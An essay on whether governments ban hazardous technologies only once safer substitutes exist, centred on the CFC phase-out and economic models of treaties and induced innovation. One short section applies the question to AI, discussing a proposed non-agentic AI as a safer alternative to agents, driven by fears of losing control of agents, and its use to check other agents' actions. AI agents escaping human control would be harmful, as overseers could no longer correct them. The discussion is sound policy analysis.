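# Safer Substitutes and Bans on Hazardous Technologies: The Historical Record and What It Suggests for Non-Agentic AI

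## What counts as a safer substitute, and the claim to be tested

A safer substitute is a substance, device or practice that does the job of a hazardous technology while causing less harm. Many writers on regulation hold that governments ban a dangerous technology once such a substitute exists, and seldom before. Their usual example is chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers used from the late 1920s as cooling fluids in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs break down the ozone in the upper atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to a treaty to cut CFCs, the Montreal Protocol. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) calculates in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that production and consumption fell by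 more than 80% within a decade.

One popular explanation for this success is that replacements were ready. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave part of the credit to American companies for leading the technical work on substitutes, and wrote that they had already begun to switch. Sunstein's main explanation was that the United States stood to gain far more from the treaty than it would pay, but a ready substitute is one reason a cost can look small. The New York Times went further in 2002, saying the treaty worked "in large part, because substitutes for the harmful chemicals were readily available" (quoted in Dugoua). Historians dispute this. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, called the idea "simply erroneous" in a reply printed in the magazine Grist. By Parson's account, the advances that proved the alternatives viable came after governments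 had decided to halve CFC use.

People disagree about the claim partly because "ban", "substitute" and "available" each cover several situations, and the claim can be true in some and false in others.

### Bans and weaker limits

A ban forbids a use, as when the United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays from 1978. A phase-out reduces a use to zero by a set date. In 1990, for example, governments meeting in London revised the Montreal Protocol to end CFC production by 2000 (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A phase-down reduces a use to a level above zero. The original 1987 Protocol was a phase-down, requiring only a 50% cut by 1998. The claim that governments banned CFCs in 1987 because substitutes were ready therefore confuses the 1987 decision with the 1990 one, and substitutes could have advanced considerably in between.

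An exemption permits a named use to continue, usually because nothing adequate can replace it. When the US Congress considered CFCs in the 1970s, it addressed "nonessential" uses and postponed action on those without substitutes, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. Rules can also let people keep using equipment they already own. US law has banned CFC-12, the old car air-conditioning fluid, in new vehicles since 1994, but air conditioners in cars built earlier may still use it.

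### What makes a substitute, and what makes it safer

*Driving Safer Chemicals Through Alternatives Assessment*, from SETAC, a society of environmental toxicologists and chemists, describes how specialists compare alternatives to a hazardous chemical. They first establish what the chemical does in the product, then ask whether anyone needs that done, and then look at both chemical and non-chemical ways of doing it. A pump-action bottle is a substitute for a CFC spray can in this sense, though it contains no new chemical. Electronics firms had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, hoped to sell them a replacement fluid, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that the firms switched to water-based cleaning or to manufacturing methods that left nothing to clean. A search of chemical patents alone would miss both substitutions.

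Whether a substitute is "safer" depends on which harms are compared. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, and its *Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP)* lists the factors it considers: ozone depletion, contribution to global warming, toxicity, flammability and likely exposure. EPA rejects a candidate if another available or potentially available substitute poses a lower overall risk, so a chemical can be less harmful than the one it replaces and still be rejected. CFCs themselves entered the market as a safer substitute for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and they were safer in those two respects.

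A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment without modification. In the late 1990s, for example, firms replaced solvents known or suspected to cause cancer with 1-bromopropane in the same processes. True drop-ins are rarer than sellers suggest. EPA's *Choosing and Using a Retrofit Refrigerant for a CFC-12 MVAC* says that no replacement for CFC-12 in cars is a drop-in, because the mechanic must drain the old fluid and attach new fittings and labels, and in some systems must also add a pressure switch or less permeable hoses.

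Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazard with something that later proves harmful, in the same way or a different one. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples, including the replacement of bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient suspected of disrupting hormones, with its close relatives bisphenol S and bisphenol F. Another example is the solvent 1-bromopropane. Within months of the switch to it, physicians were reporting severe nerve damage among workers, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*.

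The same solvent illustrates both terms because companies like replacements with a similar molecular structure, which tend to do the same job in the same machinery. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* points out that such replacements are also likely to have similar toxic effects. Removing a hazardous chemical from the market quickly makes this worse, because its users may turn to replacements whose risks are largely unknown, as the US Government Accountability Office warns in *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* (2024). This complicates the common claim, because the substitute that makes a ban easiest to pass may be the one that regulators have most reason to distrust.

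### Six stages of readiness

Whether a substitute "existed" at some date depends on how far along it was. Six stages are worth keeping apart.

| Stage | What someone has established |
|---|---|
| Known in principle | A candidate exists on paper or in a laboratory |
| Shown to work | It does the job in a real application |
| Tested for safety | Researchers have looked for toxicity, fire risk and environmental harm |
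| Made at scale | Producers can supply the market |
| Affordable | Users can bear the price |
| Accepted by users | Buyers and operators will actually use it |

HFC-134a became the leading replacement for CFC-12. DuPont identified it as a candidate in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But Dugoua notes that in 1987 scientists still had much to learn about the toxicity and physical properties of the candidate molecules, and a report on how twelve of them would behave in the atmosphere came out only in December 1988. Estimates of what such replacements would cost ranged from twice the price of CFCs, in Parson's summary of a 1979 DuPont report, to five to ten times the price of CFCs, in Maxwell and Briscoe. DuPont brought its first refrigerants of this type to market in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. So in 1987 the substitute had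 reached the first stage, being known in principle, but was still years from the fourth, being on the market.

The order in the table is sensible, but firms do not always follow it. Factories were using 1-bromopropane before anyone had tested it properly. Another CFC replacement, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production in 1987, but its toxicity severely limited its use outside foams. A substitute can also be ready for one use and years away for another, so it is safer to date readiness for each use than for a whole class of chemicals.

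A law can also change whether a substitute is affordable. As long as CFCs were on sale, few customers would pay several times as much for something else. Once a rule restricted CFCs, that comparison no longer applied, and the higher price mattered less than one might expect because the refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the market for the more expensive chemicals depended on governments to create it. In such a case, requiring a substitute to be affordable before any ban means requiring something that only the ban can bring about.

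### Three accounts of the order of events

There are three main accounts of how a hazardous technology is replaced, and each implies a different sequence of events. On the substitute-first account, the substitute makes the ban possible. On the ban-first account, the ban leads to the substitute, because firms look for one only when they must. On the stepwise account, a modest limit prompts some research, which makes a stricter limit tolerable, and so on.

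| Account | Research | Law | Sales of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute-first | Mostly finished before the law | Follows once a substitute is at hand | Begin before the law, or rise soon after it |
| Ban-first | Climbs after the law, or after a serious threat of one | Arrives while substitutes are unproven | Lag the law by years |
| Stepwise | Climbs again after each tightening | Starts with easy uses, then tightens as costs fall | Spread from easy uses to hard ones |

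All three accounts have defenders in the CFC case. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator at Montreal, held that the treaty set off the research, and Parson's chronology supports him. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* draws a similar lesson about chemicals in general, describing regulation as the primary driver of substitution in European and American experience. Dugoua supports the stepwise account, in which small but binding cuts forced firms to innovate and so lowered the expected cost of the next round. The Dialogue Earth essay argues for putting technology first, but also describes a "virtuous circle" and quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared it to the chicken and the egg. Litfin wrote that there could be no substitutes without regulation, but that in many minds "without the promise of substitutes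 there could be no regulation".

Even a substitute at the first stage of readiness might count as promising. In that case, one person could say that the substitute came first and another that the ban came first, and both could be right about the dates. They would still give a government different advice. If finished substitutes make bans possible, the government should pay for research and wait for a substitute before imposing a ban. If firms do the research only under threat of a ban, waiting will produce neither the substitute nor the ban.

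### Why successful bans cannot settle the matter

The obvious test is to collect famous bans and check whether a substitute was there. It fails for at least three reasons.

A list of bans leaves out most of the relevant cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 hazardous technologies acquire a safer substitute and 40 do not, and that governments ban 12 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. A historian who studies only the 20 bans will find that 12 had a substitute, and may conclude that substitutes lead to bans. But governments banned a fifth of each group, so in this example the substitute made no difference. To see this, the historian would also need to study the 80 technologies that stayed legal. Restricting the list to successful bans makes the problem worse. If people still need what the technology did, nearly every lasting ban will eventually have a replacement, whether it arrived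 before or after the ban, and the list will omit the bans that governments abandoned for lack of one. The most informative cases are those where a good substitute was available and nobody passed a ban, or where a government passed a ban without a substitute.

Lawmakers also tend to begin where regulation is easy. The United States banned CFC sprays when pump bottles and other cheap alternatives were already on sale, and Dugoua describes such moves as costing essentially nothing. That ban fits the substitute-first account very well, but we can infer little from it about CFCs in refrigerators.

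Reverse causation is also possible, since the substitute may exist because firms expected the ban. Parson reports that DuPont and the other producers ended their research on alternatives within a year once the threat of wide regulation faded around 1980, and that they stepped it up again after the threat returned in 1986. Some of this later research therefore came before the treaty was signed in 1987, but after the threat of regulation. The date of a law is a poor guide to when it began to influence firms, and a study that relies on that date will tend to overstate the substitute's role in bringing about the ban. A substitute can still help bring about a ban, since a company that expects to win the market for the replacement has a motive to support one. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had such a motive.

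Finally, a third factor may lead to both the substitute and the ban. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a political trigger, even though the hole's cause was still uncertain. Such an alarm could push governments to negotiate a treaty and companies to research substitutes at the same time, without either causing the other. Alarm can also affect sales. In 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, three years before the federal ban took effect, and other large companies followed.

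It is less clear how alarmed the public was by 1987. The Dialogue Earth essay cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. That is decent evidence against widespread public alarm, but the scientists, officials and executives who made the decisions may still have been alarmed.

### Why the question is asked of AI

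Technology companies are now building AI agents, systems that pursue goals by choosing and taking actions with little supervision. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors fear that people could lose control of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic AI, one that explains and predicts without goals of its own, as a "safer yet powerful alternative". Bengio and his colleagues hope that policymakers will favor it. If safer substitutes do make bans easier to pass, building such a system might make limits on agents politically feasible. Critics answer that it would not stop anyone from building agents. A reader commenting on *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, a response to an earlier version of the proposal, objected that bad actors could use open-source AI or develop their own. Introducing a 2026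 conversation with Bengio, the interviewer Robert Wiblin said the main practical objection until recently was that the world wants agents and this system isn't one. Bengio and his colleagues concede part of the point, since one planned use of their system is to check the actions of agents that other people build anyway.

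## What economic theory predicts

An international ban depends on whether governments decide to give up a hazardous technology and whether firms decide to spend money on a replacement. Economists have modeled both decisions, and their models only partly support the idea that a cheaper substitute makes a ban easier. In the simplest model of a treaty, a cheaper substitute can even reduce the number of countries that join.

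### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett developed the best-known theory of how governments decide whether to join and stay in a treaty. It starts from the fact that no authority can make a country honor a treaty the way a national court can make a firm honor a contract. A country that breaks a treaty may face a case at the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force it to defend itself there or to bear a punishment. A country can also refuse to sign, or withdraw after giving notice. A treaty therefore lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside, and Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing.

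The obstacle is free riding. When one country gives up a chemical that damages the ozone layer, every country benefits but only that country pays, so each would like the others to stop while it keeps using the chemical. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett modeled this problem both as a one-time decision and as a game repeated indefinitely. Both models suggested that treaties would achieve little.

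Karp (2018) describes the one-time version as having two stages. Countries first choose whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Membership is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, ten countries use a hazardous technology. Each country that stops gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3, and pays 10 to switch to the best available substitute.

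A country that stops alone loses 7, so none does. If all ten stopped, each would receive 30 and pay 10, for a gain of 20. Three countries acting together would receive 9 each, less than the cost, so they would not act. Four would receive 12 each and gain 2. If one of the four left, the other three would no longer find it worthwhile to continue, and the country that left would end up with 0 instead of 2, so all four stay.

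A fifth country already receives 12 from the efforts of the four and pays nothing. If it joined, its benefit would rise to 15, but it would keep only 5 after paying 10, so it stays out, as do the other five outsiders. The ten countries together gain 80, of which the six outsiders receive 72. If all ten had stopped, they would have gained 200.

Now suppose a better substitute cuts the cost to 5. Two countries acting together each receive 6 and gain 1, so two are enough to make a treaty worthwhile. A third country would gain 4 as a member but 6 as an outsider, so it stays out. The stable group shrinks from four to two, and the total gain falls from 80 to 50, although full cooperation would now bring 250. At the higher cost, the group of four held together because it would have collapsed if any member had left. At the lower cost, countries leave because the group can survive without them.

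If the cost falls to 2.5, a country that stops gains 0.5 whatever the others do, so all ten stop without needing a treaty. Sunstein places the United States in roughly this position on CFCs, because he judges that acting alone was worthwhile for it and for some other nations.

In this version of the model, a substitute makes the treaty smaller until the cost drops below a country's own benefit, and then makes it unnecessary, so the substitute does not help gradually. Dugoua calls this the "dismal conclusion" of Barrett's theory: self-enforcing agreements appear only when we don't really need them.

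### How much depends on the setup

Membership shrinks from four to two because each country has only a yes-or-no choice. In an explanation of Barrett's model published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), each country instead chooses how much to cut. Each country's net benefit is ωQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut by all countries, q is the country's own cut, and ω and c set the size of benefits and costs. With three or more countries, the stable treaty then has three members, whatever the cuts cost. In FAO's example with ten countries, the treaty raises their combined net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

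Other formulas give different numbers. If each further cut brings less benefit than the one before, anywhere from none to all of the countries may sign. But when many countries share the problem, a treaty attracts many members only if it adds very little to what they would have done anyway. According to FAO, the conclusion that a treaty among many countries can do little is robust across the formulas. If one country out of a hundred defects, the others lose only slightly, so it is in their interest to retaliate only slightly.

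Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can threaten to retaliate later, but Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that they can also renegotiate, and often do. A threat that would hurt everyone is hard to believe if everyone would prefer to call it off. Still, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that although three countries are too many to cooperate fully on some problems, even 200 can do so on others. Karp also points out that the early pessimistic results rested on particular algebraic examples.

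The models also usually assume self-interest. Kolstad (2011) confirms that a purely self-interested party contributes only when its own return exceeds its cost, as in the example with a cost of 2.5. If people also care about others, roughly a tenth of them would contribute even at a return of 0.4 per unit spent. However, Kolstad found that this concern for others tends to make stable treaty groups smaller.

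Having many signatories does not prove that a treaty has succeeded. Barrett notes that every country can join a treaty that requires too little of each of them, in which case countries free ride as members rather than by staying out.

### Adding a trade penalty

The result changes if members can penalize outsiders, for example by refusing to trade with them. Suppose nine of the ten countries have joined and the cost of stopping is 10. The tenth would receive a net benefit of 20 if it joined, or 27 minus the penalty if it stayed out and benefited from the others' efforts. It joins if the penalty is at least 7, assuming that a country joins when both choices are equally good. If a better substitute cuts the cost to 5, joining is worth 25, and a penalty of 2 is enough. The penalty needed for full membership is the cost of stopping minus the country's own benefit from stopping, so every reduction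 in cost now makes full membership easier to achieve.

A trade penalty also tends to grow with membership. Suppose each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 1. When stopping costs 10, a country joins only after seven others have, so the four that would join voluntarily are too few to bring in more. When stopping costs 5, two members are enough to bring in a third, and the growing penalty eventually brings in everyone else. Barrett makes the general point that, with sanctions on outsiders, every country prefers to join if enough others do.

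Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe. The best theoretical support for the substitute-first account is therefore that a substitute can lower the necessary penalty to a level governments would actually impose, although it does not produce the treaty by itself.

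A credible threat may never have to be carried out. The Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them, and Barrett reports that the threat alone changed countries' behavior. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had no comparable threat. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could insist on a generous target for that period before agreeing to join. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target.

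Trade penalties explain only part of the difference. Barrett lists several of Montreal's other advantages, including modest substitution costs, large health benefits and a fund to pay developing countries' expenses. Trade penalties would also be harder to design for greenhouse gases, because making almost any product releases them. Even the Montreal negotiators had to drop a planned ban on goods made using CFCs but not containing them, because experts found it infeasible.

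### When keeping the hazard gives an advantage over rivals

Besides saving money, a country that stays out often gains from the others' restraint. If some countries restrict a chemical, their producers may lose customers to producers elsewhere, which Barrett calls trade leakage.

Suppose, in the example, that a country gains an extra 4 if it keeps the hazard after all its rivals have given it up. The penalty needed for full membership then rises by 4, to the cost of stopping, minus the country's own benefit from stopping, plus this extra gain.

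| Cost of stopping | Stable group without penalty or advantage | Penalty needed for full membership | Penalty needed if keeping the hazard brings an advantage of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 countries | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 countries | 2 | 6 |
| 2.5 | All, unprompted | None | 3.5 |

At a cost of 2.5, every country would stop without a treaty if continuing alone brought no advantage. With that advantage, a country whose rivals have all stopped would rather continue unless it faces a penalty of at least 3.5. Even with a free substitute, a penalty of 1 would be needed. To remove the problem, the substitute would have to eliminate the advantage as well as the cost.

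Leakage helps in one way, by giving members who want to protect their own producers a selfish reason to restrict trade with outsiders. Barrett thinks this is mainly why the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions was credible. But if a hazardous technology makes a country militarily stronger, it would take a larger penalty to make outsiders give it up, and members would have no industry to protect by imposing one.

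### Why firms look for substitutes, and why they may not

Research can lower the cost of stopping, which the example treats as fixed. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when something firms need becomes more expensive, inventors work on ways to use less of it, an idea known as induced innovation. Daron Acemoglu revived it in 1998 as "directed technical change", which also covers the effects of regulation and market size. A firm that expects a hazardous chemical to become costly or illegal has a reason to research alternatives, and a stronger one if many customers will need them.

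Dugoua, whose patent counts support this view in the CFC case, adds it to Barrett's model by assuming that cuts made today lower the cost of later cuts, which is the simplest form of the stepwise account. In the worked example, early efforts might lower the cost from 10 to 5 and the necessary penalty from 7 to 2. The process still needs some way to keep members from leaving, because without a penalty the same fall in cost would shrink the group from four to two.

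Induced innovation also requires firms to believe the rule will last. Suppose research costs a firm 30 and earns it 100 if the rule stays in force, but nothing if the government relaxes it. The firm will do the research only if it thinks the rule has more than a 30% chance of lasting.

This is a particular problem for a technology-forcing rule, which requires performance that no commercial product yet achieves. If no firm has a solution by the deadline, the government must either impose very high costs on the public or relax the rule. Firms can foresee this, and they can benefit from failing to innovate, because the government is more likely to relax the rule if they all hold back.

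Something like this may have happened in California, which adopted a zero-emission vehicle rule in 1990. Hart (2018) reports in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* that the rule prompted a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development, and that the state had to scale it back. Hart's explanation is that carmakers saw no way to comply at a reasonable price. Because it is hard to distinguish firms that can't innovate from firms that choose not to, the case doesn't prove that carmakers held back deliberately.

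Hart's review of the research lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. Several concern the rule's credibility: firms doubt that courts or legislators will rescue them from it, fear the consequences of breaking it, and expect it to become stricter. If enforcement is weak, firms may work on evading the rule instead, as Volkswagen did when it built devices that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

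In the model of *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a government sometimes does best by regulating with some probability instead of with certainty. The uncertain threat can still encourage cleaner technology, and it is credible because the government has no reason to go back on it later.

If a government openly follows the substitute-first account and promises to ban a product only after someone finds a substitute, the product's sole manufacturer has a good reason not to find one.

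### Firms that gain from a stricter rule

The manufacturer's calculation changes when it has competitors. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models this in four steps. A regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much research to do, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms compete for customers. The regulator wants the best outcome for society, so cheaper compliance normally leads it to set a stricter standard.

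Research therefore has two opposing effects on a firm's profits, besides its direct cost and benefit. It leads to a stricter standard for the firm itself, which discourages research. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But the stricter standard also applies to the firm's rivals, and if they find it harder to meet, the firm gains customers, an effect economists call "raising rivals' costs."

A monopolist has no rivals, so only the discouraging effect remains. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator is free to revise the standard. The regulator then requires a 77% cut in harm per unit of output, compared with 90% if it could commit to a standard in advance. With two competing firms, the cut is 97% without commitment and 98% with it. Neither firm risks holding back on research, because the other could then innovate and gain an advantage.

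Firms in the model influence the rule only by making a strict one cheaper, not by lobbying. But the same motive gives a firm with a lead in substitutes a reason to lobby for a ban, and Puller cites cases where companies seem to have acted on it. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then pressed for stricter efficiency rules. The oil company Unocal researched cleaner gasoline and presented results to California's air regulator without mentioning its pending patents. The state adopted standards that overlapped with the patents, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. Some analysts interpret DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in the same way.

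Puller's result holds only under certain conditions. The leader must be able to keep its discovery to itself. If at least 80% of the benefit of its research leaks to the rival, neither firm in Puller's example does any research. The result also depends on how far the rival's compliance costs exceed the leader's. When the gap is modest, the regulator eases the standard to keep the rival in business, and the leader has little reason to do more research. When the gap is larger, the leader innovates heavily, the standard becomes very strict and the rival leaves the market. When it is larger still, the regulator prefers not to regulate at all.

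The two effects also depend on the type of rule. Under a pollution tax, better technology leads the regulator to lower the tax, which helps the firm's rivals as well as the firm, so the effects reverse. Puller also warns that the numerical results are sensitive to the formulas used and does not try to generalize them. The contrast between one producer and several is useful for assessing the common claim about bans. Whether a substitute appears, and whether its owner wants a ban, may depend less on the chemistry than on how many firms are competing and how far ahead one of them is.

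## CFCs: what the records of companies and negotiators show

Puller's model suggests that a firm with a lead in substitutes tends to support a ban on the old product. DuPont, which had worked on CFC replacements since the 1970s, did eventually support a ban. But its main replacement for the refrigerant CFC-12 was still at an early stage when governments made the first big decision.

| Date | Event | State of HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 |
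|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland warn that CFCs destroy ozone | Chemists can name candidates on paper |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most sprays | Known in principle |
| 1979–80 | DuPont reports on alternatives; EPA raises the prospect of a freeze on all CFC production | Known in principle, with a possible way of making it |
| About 1981 | Producers stop their research | No change |
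| 1986 | EPA holds a workshop on alternatives; American industry accepts a mild limit | No change |
| September 1987 | Governments agree to cut CFCs by 50% | Still unproven in use, with safety testing at an early stage |
| March 1988 | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs | Long-term safety tests about to begin |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 | Tests continue; DuPont's first commercial plant is due that year |
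| November 1992 | Governments bring the date forward to 1996 | On sale; carmakers are preparing to use it |

The last column applies only to refrigeration and car air conditioning. Spray cans and circuit boards had quite different histories.

### Spray cans in America and Europe

In 1974 cosmetic and household sprays produced about half of the world's ozone-depleting emissions, weighted by the damage each chemical does. That figure comes from *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by four people who helped carry out the Montreal Protocol. Cheap alternatives were already on sale, including hydrocarbon propellants. These cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's spray industry led its own switch, with government support.

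Almost every American company had stopped using CFCs in sprays before the federal ban of 1978, so the ban mostly confirmed a change already made. According to GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report to Congress, production of CFCs for American sprays quickly fell by 95% because of the ban, public concern and economic circumstances.

European companies had access to the same propellants. A few countries, including Sweden and Norway, restricted CFC sprays, but most of Europe kept using them. European manufacturers said no alternatives were available, although the sprays they exported to the United States had contained no CFCs since the American ban. Andersen and colleagues estimate that cosmetic and household sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, again weighted by damage to the ozone layer.

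This comparison is one of the most informative in the history of CFCs because the substitute was the same on both sides of the Atlantic. A cheap, finished replacement was on sale for about a decade without leading most European governments to ban the product it replaced.

The Montreal Protocol led European spray makers to adopt hydrocarbons in large numbers, many years after these substitutes for CFCs became available. The political scientist Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how the spray makers first hoped for a drop-in substitute and considered HCFC-22, which the CFC producers were promoting. Then Johnson Wax and a few others began to advertise products without any ozone-depleting chemicals, and the rest of the industry followed them to hydrocarbons. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to meet a target of cutting CFCs in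 sprays by 90% by the end of 1990.

### The failed proposal of 1980

Refrigeration had no comparable substitute. In 1980 EPA announced that it was considering a freeze on total American production of CFCs, which would have affected refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, but it never issued the rule. This looks like good evidence for the substitute-first account, since CFCs were banned in sprays, where a replacement existed.

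Officials gave different reasons at the time. GAO reports that EPA cited scientific uncertainty. Many Americans thought the spray ban had already solved the problem, and a recession had slowed the growth of CFC use. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and that the new Reagan administration disliked the proposal. DuPont also helped organize a lobbying group of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lack of a substitute refrigerant probably made the users in that group more determined. But the forecast had fallen so far that the proposal might well have failed even if a substitute had been ready. Sprays were also easier to attack because shoppers could boycott them, and were unlikely to boycott refrigerators.

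### How ten years became five

DuPont publicly described how ready its CFC alternatives were on several occasions, and each time it had a reason to slant its account. Its first major report appeared in 1979 according to Parson's account in Grist, or in 1980 according to the company. In Parson's summary, DuPont reported that alternatives were possible in principle, but that all of them faced serious obstacles and any of them would take ten years to develop. EPA was then considering broad limits on CFCs, so DuPont stood to gain if officials concluded that substitutes were far off.

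The producers ended their research soon afterwards. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

In mid-1986 EPA invited DuPont to present what it knew at a workshop. Parson says the company had learned nothing new since its earlier message and repeated it. This time environmental advocates and EPA officials presented the message more hopefully, and most people took it to mean that some of the chemicals could work after several more years of development and at a higher price. Parson thinks this helped the negotiations a little.

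That September Joseph Glas, the head of DuPont's CFC division, sent out a position statement supporting an international limit on emissions. DuPont said it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if it had the necessary incentives, which neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided. The company would need that time to finish toxicity tests, build factories and help customers change their equipment.

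The estimate fell from ten years to five during a period when, by Parson's account, DuPont had done almost no research. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is Parson's paraphrase and the second depended on incentives, but a change in chemistry can't explain the difference. Neither figure is good evidence of how far along the substitutes were. The 1986 statement is more useful as an admission that the timing depended on incentives, which supports Maxwell and Briscoe's point that the market for substitutes depended on governments.

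Documents written for EPA give a better idea of how ready the CFC substitutes were. The consulting firm Radian reported in September 1987, the month governments signed the Montreal Protocol, that chemists had made the leading candidates in laboratories years before. Companies had dropped most of them because they worked less well than CFCs and cost more to produce. Safety tests were incomplete, particularly for long-term exposure. EPA wanted to show that CFCs were replaceable, so it had no obvious reason to commission bad news about the replacements. According to GAO, DuPont told a congressional subcommittee in January 1987 that three candidates had failed preliminary toxicity tests. EPA's scientists were worried about one of the three because it had caused tumors in rats.

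### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont supported a limit on CFCs even though it had no finished substitute in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe found several reasons, only some of which concern substitutes. CFC use was growing again, and two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss. The company also expected to face strict American rules if it did nothing. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued EPA in 1984, and the settlement required the agency to propose regulations by December 1987 or explain why none were necessary.

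American producers would have especially disliked a rule that applied only in the United States. A treaty would at least restrain their European competitors too. The American companies had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray ban, while the Europeans kept selling CFCs for sprays. The ban also left the American companies with too much factory capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

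It might also give DuPont a better business. CFCs were by then a bulk commodity with poor margins. Only a few large companies would be able to make the replacements, and they could charge more for them. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw even a freeze on production as the start of a transition, because customers in growing markets would abandon a product whose supply could not grow.

All of this required only that DuPont believe it could develop a substitute sooner or more cheaply than its rivals, not that it already have one. Its behavior during the negotiations also suggests that it wanted a slow transition. EPA pushed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. Parson says the American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the proposed 50% cut and kept insisting, into early 1988, that alternatives were unproven. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont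 ultimately supported the Protocol because it preferred a diluted treaty to a stricter American law. Both accounts can be true, since DuPont could have fought the proposal and then accepted it as the lesser evil.

### March 1988

In early March 1988 Heckert, by then chairman, was still refusing to stop production. Three senators had reminded DuPont of its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, and he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. On March 24 DuPont called for a total phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

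DuPont attributed the decision entirely to science, and a company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are skeptical. DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, and one vice-president argued that if DuPont did not act, another producer would announce its exit first and take the credit. CFCs also accounted for only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so leaving the business was a smaller sacrifice than it sounded.

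According to its own staff, DuPont had made no recent breakthrough. The newspaper's follow-up the next day, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, reported that DuPont expected refrigeration substitutes to take at least five years. HFC-134a still had to pass its safety tests, and Joseph Steed, the division's environmental manager, said there were no guarantees. Steed also revealed that a promising replacement for CFC-113, the fluid used to clean circuit boards, had turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. These admissions are fairly convincing because a company trying to keep its customers would normally prefer to reassure them.

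DuPont had therefore promised to give up CFCs while its main substitute was still in the middle of the readiness stages. It promised to stop as substitutes became available, with 2000 as the target, which gave it some flexibility.

### Research spending and the race to make HFC-134a

DuPont's spending on substitutes followed the threat of regulation fairly closely.

| Period | DuPont's spending on CFC substitutes |
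|---|---|
| 1975–80 | About $70 million in total |
| 1981–85 | Research program halted |
| 1986–87 | Program revived; amount unknown |
| 1988 | More than $30 million |
| 1989 | More than $45 million |

Falkner took the amounts from trade magazines of 1988 and 1989. They probably originated with DuPont, which by then wanted customers to see it as the leader. The 1988 figure was also partly planned spending and, according to GAO, included production as well as research. The exact sums are therefore doubtful, but the pattern of a large program, a halt and then a larger program matches Parson's and Heckert's accounts.

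DuPont began its substitute program after the 1974 warning, when Congress was already discussing restrictions, and ended it when the threat of restrictions passed. Supporters of the substitute-first account can still reasonably point to the $70 million DuPont spent, which is a lot of money for "preliminary" work and gave the company a head start when it resumed.

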